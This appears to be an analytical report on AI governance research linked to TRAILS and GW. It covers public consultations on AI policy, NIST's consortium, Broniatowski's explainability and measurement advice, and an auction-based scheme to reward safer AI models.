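Colombia ran the weakest process. Its science ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened, but neither the announcement nor the ministry's social media posts included the draft. One respondent complained of trouble finding it. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after comments closed, and Aaronson and Moreno describe its structure and content as the same as the draft's. When they asked about this, the ministry replied that its technical staff had analyzed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but it did not identify any.

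Australia did much more to consult the public. Besides the discussion paper and a two-month comment period, it held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for about 200 more. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may have helped turnout. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government program that had unlawfully used automated tools to claim back welfare payments.

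In January 2024 the Australian government published an interim response that matched concerns with measures to address them. The government set up a temporary group of experts to advise on AI guardrails and promised to consider a permanent body, citing submissions that had asked for specialized oversight. The submissions it answered included those from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and one anonymous individual.

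Yet Australia gets the same three ticks as the other two. Aaronson and Moreno added two levels to the spectrum, "acknowledge" and "responsive". They rate none of the three governments as responsive because none "really took the comments they received and changed policies." Immediately afterwards, they describe how feedback had influenced the creation of Australia's expert group.

The rating is defensible because the group was temporary, its work ended in September 2024, and appointing advisers is a common way to postpone a decision. But if "responsive" means a lasting change in policy, the authors should have said so and explained what change would have counted. Australia had published a discussion paper rather than a draft policy, so there was no earlier text against which to measure a change. The study's fifth question is whether the government provided evidence that it had used the feedback.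 Australia did and Colombia did not, but the table doesn't show this difference, which is the most useful one in the study.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text reports 81 anonymous individual submissions in Australia, but the table gives 47, and 81 is the American figure. The text and table also differ on trade associations' share of the Australian comments. The paper covers these countries partly because they publish the comments they receive, so it leaves out governments that keep comments private, as Canada does.

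### Is one percent a fair test?

Aaronson and Moreno stress that less than one percent of the population responded in each country. The rates were far below that, at about one comment per million people in the United States, one per 700,000 in Colombia and one per 52,000 in Australia.

But no consultation of this kind could be expected to hear from one percent of the population, which in the United States would mean about 3.4 million comments. One official spending five minutes on each would need around 140 years of full-time work to read them. More comments would not necessarily be more representative, because the people who write in are those who care most or have most at stake. A random sample of about a thousand people gives a better picture of public opinion than a million volunteers.

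Comments are useful for finding arguments and facts that officials have missed, and one well-informed submission can do that. It would therefore be fairer to judge a consultation by whether any of the people a policy affects commented, and whether officials dealt with their points. Aaronson raises the first issue herself when she notes how few consumers wrote to NTIA, and this is a stronger criticism than the one about percentages.

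### The missing evidence on trust

Much of this research rests on the claim that governments will earn more trust in AI and in the rules for it by listening to the public. None of the studies tests this claim. They record what governments did, and nobody asked the 326 American commenters, or anyone else, whether the experience had changed their confidence in NTIA.

Aaronson and Moreno cite OECD surveys in which 32 percent of people thought their government would probably adopt opinions expressed in a consultation, and 39 percent had high or moderately high trust in their national government. Both numbers are low, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. People who distrust a government for unrelated reasons will also expect it to ignore them. Consultation could even reduce trust if people write in and then hear nothing, as Aaronson's title implies.

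An agency could test the claim fairly cheaply by sending a randomly chosen half of its commenters a short explanation of what it did with their points, then surveying both halves. Australia's numbered submissions would have made this quite easy.

### What she would do instead

Aaronson and Moreno announce eight recommendations, though their final list has seven:

- Support AI literacy and provide clearer background material.
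- Maintain comment portals with a named contact.
- Advertise calls for comment widely, using trusted voices.
- Hold regular online town halls.
- Try policy hackathons, public challenges and crowdsourcing.
- Include underrepresented groups, such as people without reliable internet access.
- Respond to what people say.

The eighth recommendation, which appears only in the summary, is to do more to give citizens an opportunity to comment. Most of these recommendations would bring in more comments. But the paper's main criticism is that officials don't answer the comments they already get, and advertising consultations better without replying would disappoint more people. Publishing a list of the main points raised, with the government's answer to each, would address this criticism more directly and needs no new technology.

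In the earlier paper, Aaronson is more interested in citizen assemblies, which bring together a random or representative group of people, teach them about a subject and ask for their conclusions. This addresses self-selection, since the organizers choose whom to invite. In 2023 Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, convened 40 Americans online to hear experts and discuss AI's use in areas such as health records and facial recognition. Foundation money paid for their time, and the US government had no part in the assembly. Aaronson reports that people generally leave such assemblies able to explain AI and feeling heard. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether people outside the assembly trust the result or whether a government would act on it.

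Aaronson also writes that France, the European Union and Taiwan have held AI assemblies with random samples of the public. The sources she cites for France and the EU appear to be ordinary calls for comment, the method she criticizes, so her evidence for those two cases is weaker than it looks.

Her better examples come from companies. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a representative group of Americans to draft principles for a language model. The organizers reported that a model trained on those principles was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own, and equally capable. This is a rare case where public input can be traced to a changed product.

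Meta and Stanford University ran a much larger exercise in December 2022, with nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries. Participants spent a weekend discussing 56 proposals on online bullying and harassment. A matched group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without joining the discussions, so the organizers could separate the effect of deliberating from other changes in opinion. Research on AI consultations needs a comparison group like this. Aaronson describes the method but doesn't report the results or say whether Meta adopted any of the proposals.

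Software might make deliberation easier. Aaronson and Moreno describe a Carnegie Mellon study in which groups of 75 brainstormed both in an ordinary chat room and on a platform that uses language models to help large groups reach shared answers. More than 80 percent of participants felt "more heard" on the platform. But they were comparing two ways of talking to each other, and no officials took part.

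Citizen science, the alternative Aaronson proposes at the end of her paper, has the least support. The term usually means that members of the public help gather or analyze research data, for example by counting birds. She argues that it makes contributors feel valued, but admits that the data can be inaccurate or unrepresentative and that many people may find it too much work. She cites projects in Taiwan and New Zealand, from 2014 and 2016, as precedents for using it in policy. Those projects used Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements and shows where the groups agree. This is online deliberation, which may well suit AI policy but is a different method from the one she recommends.

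## Meetings, advice and proposals put before the federal government

Most of TRAILS's documented contact with the federal government is with NIST, which partly funds the institute. TRAILS has hosted a NIST consortium and put a NIST speaker on a conference panel, and its deputy director wrote a report for the agency before TRAILS existed. Records of contact with Congress are much harder to find.

### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

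In February 2024 the Commerce Department launched the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), a group of companies, universities and other organizations that would help NIST develop ways to test AI and manage its risks. TRAILS joined at the start, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD TRAILS Joins Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*.

The members met only online until December 2024, when they gathered at the University of Maryland. By then they numbered more than 290. GW TAI (2025) names TRAILS as the host and describes a reception GW TAI held the evening before, where GW students presented projects such as companion robots for children with autism. Szajnfarber said many members had joined to "co-create the early governance structures" for AI.

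NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists three pieces of work that members presented: a voluntary template for reporting how an organization manages the risks of generative AI, ways to test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and safeguards for models that companies offer as online services. NIST doesn't name the members behind each piece, so it is unclear whether TRAILS contributed anything beyond the venue.

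The consortium then went quiet, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, since NIST did publish a short summary of the Maryland meeting, but the scarcity of records explains why outsiders can't trace what any one member achieved.

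On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and directed it toward measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The consortium now has six task groups, including a revived one on chemical and biological security. Another will write standard templates for documenting datasets and models. This is close to what Aaronson wants for training data, although NIST attributes the idea to existing practice and community input.

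### Three conferences at GW

The Hub and TRAILS held their first large event on data, "Data Governance in the Age of Generative AI", at GW on December 7 and 8, 2023. Aaronson and Zable organized the program, and *Data Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2023), published by the think tank Open Future, lists Open Future as a partner. Aaronson's résumé lists $42,000 from the Omidyar and Bertelsmann foundations for a generative AI conference that year, so the foundations probably paid for part of the event.

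Academics, company staff and government officials attended the six panels and three keynote discussions, according to TRAILS's *Addressing Gaps in Data Governance to Promote Trust in Generative AI* (2023). The first panel debated whether people who post content online should get new protections when developers use it to train models, because the organizers saw growing evidence that such people were becoming less willing to share. Other sessions covered how firms obtain data and whether they should open their models to outside review. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Hub News* announced that recordings of every session were on YouTube.

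TRAILSCon 2025, held at GW that February, was about AI at work and sold out with more than 350 participants. Broniatowski chaired a panel on evaluation with speakers from NIST, Microsoft, Cornell and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to UMIACS's *TRAILSCon 2025 Examined Trustworthy AI at Work* (2025), one argument was that consistent benchmarks would help researchers compare systems and help the public understand what each tool does and how well it does it.

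In the closing session, Aaronson said she was unusually hopeful about AI's effect on work because the debate had begun early. Broniatowski warned that people who don't trust AI won't adopt it, and said that those who do can help developers make tools that suit their purpose. TRAILS had started with a broader case for trust, acknowledging that users sometimes trust a system too much.

At TRAILSCon 2026, on March 4 and 5, Michael Madaio, a research scientist at Google, questioned the benchmarks themselves. He said evaluators may mark a generated picture as accurate because a landmark is in the right country, but miss cultural details that are wrong or insulting. He and his colleagues had held workshops with communities in three South Asian countries, which led to five ways to evaluate such images. His approach is hard to combine with the previous year's call for consistency, because a measure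 that people in one country helped design may suit them well but be of little use to an agency that needs one standard for everybody.

It isn't clear whether any of these discussions reached an agency in a usable form. UMIACS mentions no recommendation or document from the 2025 event, and GW Today names no federal official in its account of the 2026 event. Officials may have taken ideas back to their offices, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

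### Broniatowski's advice to NIST

Broniatowski's work for NIST is much better documented. In April 2021, two years before TRAILS began, the agency published *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report he had written as a member of its Information Technology Laboratory. Broniatowski (2021) argued that engineers were confusing two things that users need from an AI system. An explanation describes how the system produced its output, and an interpretation tells people what the output means for their purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

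His longer example is a rental application that an algorithm recommends rejecting. The explanation would give the formula, the weight of each factor and the applicant's own numbers, and show that the result fell below the cutoff. Few applicants could use that information. The interpretation would be that the applicant looks risky because they have no rental history, so they would at least know what to work on.

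He bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people store information both as exact details ("verbatim") and as basic meaning ("gist"), and they prefer to decide using the simplest gist that still separates their options. If a system calculates a 5 to 10 percent chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial, the useful gist is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help and might cause side effects. A good doctor may still prescribe them to a patient who is especially prone to infection.

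Developers and users therefore need different outputs. A developer can use the weights to find a bug, while the same numbers may only confuse a tenant or a doctor. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which people given a simpler, more transparent model predicted no better than others. They may also have become worse at correcting the model's mistakes because they had too much information to absorb.

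The distinction matters for regulation because American credit rules require lenders to disclose the main reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors they considered. A simple reason is acceptable under such a rule only if it is the actual reason, so a helpful interpretation still depends on a correct explanation. In the rental example, an analyst could check the formula and confirm that rental history counted most. Broniatowski acknowledges that many modern systems, especially deep neural networks, are much harder to analyze.

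He also co-wrote NIST's broader guidance, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). His own report mainly reviewed earlier psychology research and offered little direct evidence about AI users. *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) set out to provide such evidence by applying psychological measurement to explainability and interpretability separately.

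### What a metric can miss

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. TRAILS supported a workshop on the "measure" function in October 2023. Broniatowski has since concentrated on how organizations misuse measurement. In a June 2026 talk to college teachers, summarized in AI in Cybersecurity Education's *Guest Speaker* (2026), he objected that organizations reduce qualities such as safety and fairness to rigid numbers, although nobody has settled how to verify those qualities.

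One of his examples is a healthcare algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for medical need. If two patients are equally sick but one lives far from a clinic and rarely sees a doctor, less is spent on that patient, so the algorithm rates their need as lower. It may therefore direct help to the wrong person even when it predicts spending very accurately.

His 2021 report gives a neater example, using invented programs that detect malicious accounts. One is right 52.4 percent of the time and another only 26.7 percent. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the second is more useful, because reversing its answers would make it right 73.3 percent of the time, while the first is barely better than tossing a coin. A manager ranking the programs by accuracy would discard the second, but an expert would see its value immediately because they know what the numbers are for.

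Broniatowski also worries about rare disasters, because in some information systems a few extreme events cause most of the damage. A long record of good results may therefore be a poor guide to the worst case. He wants organizations to draw up their requirements with the people a system affects, including marginalized groups and "lay experts", who know a problem from experience.

Such people might well have noticed that spending was the wrong measure of need. But they can't replace measurement, because someone still has to compare a revised algorithm's scores with how sick people are to show that it treats the distant patient more fairly. Participation is also a doubtful remedy for disasters nobody has experienced yet.

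### Testimony and written comments

Well before TRAILS existed, Aaronson testified before the US International Trade Commission, which studies trade questions for the federal government. Her slides are undated but refer to the NAFTA renegotiation that began in 2017. The commission wanted to know how digital protectionism affected American firms. Aaronson replied that only the United States had an official definition of it, and that the definition kept changing. She urged the commission to examine trade barriers by type of data, such as personal, public or confidential business data, because other governments were starting to think that way, though she has since argued almost the opposite about AI training data.

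In the slides, she also complained that the government had no strategy for deciding when a foreign policy distorted trade, or for compensating the firms and workers it hurt. She asked which agency should decide, a question that became more pressing when USTR changed course on digital trade in 2023.

According to her résumé, Senators William Roth and Max Baucus and Representatives Robert Matsui and Amo Houghton wrote forewords to two of her books on trade, published in 1996 and 2001.

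We found no congressional testimony on AI or digital trade by a TRAILS or GW researcher. The witnesses at the November 2022 hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Opportunities and Challenges for Trade Policy in the Digital Economy* (2024) came from a services trade association, the AFL-CIO and two think tanks. Those at a September 2025 House hearing on AI came from a technology trade association and two think tanks. These are only two hearings, and the first took place before TRAILS existed.

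In 2025 the White House science office asked for written comments on its AI Action Plan and then on a new research strategy. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, keeps the 333 responses to the second request in a file titled *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. No submission from TRAILS or GW's AI researchers is known for either request, though a search of the individual responses or Regulations.gov could find one.

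### An auction that rewards safer models

Some researchers connected with TRAILS design regulations themselves. TRAILS publicizes a scheme from Furong Huang's group at the University of Maryland as the first auction-based system for regulating AI. The paper behind it, *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024), credits military research agencies, a different NSF award and several companies, but not the TRAILS grant. The scheme is an academic proposal, and there is no sign that the group has submitted it to an agency.

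The scheme would work like this:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety score. It also announces a deadline and a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then submits the model. It can't recover the money if the model fails.
3. The regulator tests every model and bans those below the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random. Companies may release both models in a pair, but only the safer one earns the prize.

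Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers pay their bids too. Here, the bid is whatever a company spends on safety.

If the regulator set only a minimum, a company would spend just enough to pass, since anything more would be wasted. The prize changes the calculation. Bornstein and colleagues show that a company's best bid is

b = p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

where p is the cost of reaching the minimum, v is what the prize is worth to that company, and F(v) is the share of rivals who value the prize less. Companies that value the prize more spend more, so F(v) is also the company's chance of winning.

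Suppose that passing costs $30 million and that the prize is worth anything from zero to $50 million, spread evenly across companies. A company that values it at $40 million should spend an extra $16 million. It will then beat 80 percent of its rivals, so the prize is worth $32 million to it on average, leaving a gain of $16 million. If it spent only $9 million extra, its chance of winning would drop to 60 percent and its gain to $15 million. Spending $25 million extra would guarantee the prize, but its gain would also fall to $15 million.

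The prize can also attract companies that would otherwise stay away. A company that values releasing a model at $28 million wouldn't pay $30 million to pass. But if it values the prize at $20 million, it can spend $34 million in total, win 40 percent of the time and come out $2 million ahead on average.

Bornstein and colleagues checked the formula with 100,000 simulated contests between two companies. A company that departed from the recommended bid did worse on average. They also calculated that the auction would raise participation by around 15 percent and spending by around 20 percent compared with a plain minimum. The gain in participation disappears when passing is very cheap or very expensive. Their abstract presents the 20 percent as a rise in compliance, but they calculated a rise in spending. Because the simulated companies followed the theory's assumptions, the results confirm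 the mathematics but are weak evidence of how Google or OpenAI would behave.

Random pairing can be unfair, since the second-safest model wins nothing if it is paired with the safest. The group suggests repeating the draw many times, or dividing the prize by rank so that a company in the middle gets half.

The harder problem is measuring safety. The scheme assumes that a regulator can express safety as one number, that the company and the regulator test on similar data, and that spending more always produces a higher score. To support the last assumption, the group trained programs to classify faces by gender. As they raised the share of training pictures from an underrepresented racial group from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This is good evidence for one kind of fairness, where the remedy was already known, but nobody has shown that spending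 more protects as reliably against other risks, such as biological misuse.

Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute as proof that a single score is feasible. The nonprofit grades AI companies by averaging experts' ratings in several areas. In an average, a high rating for privacy could offset a low one for catastrophe preparedness, the kind of mistake Broniatowski warns about. A regulator could set a separate minimum for each danger, but companies would still compete for the prize on the combined score. They would spend their extra money on whatever raised that score most cheaply, including practice on the regulator's tests.
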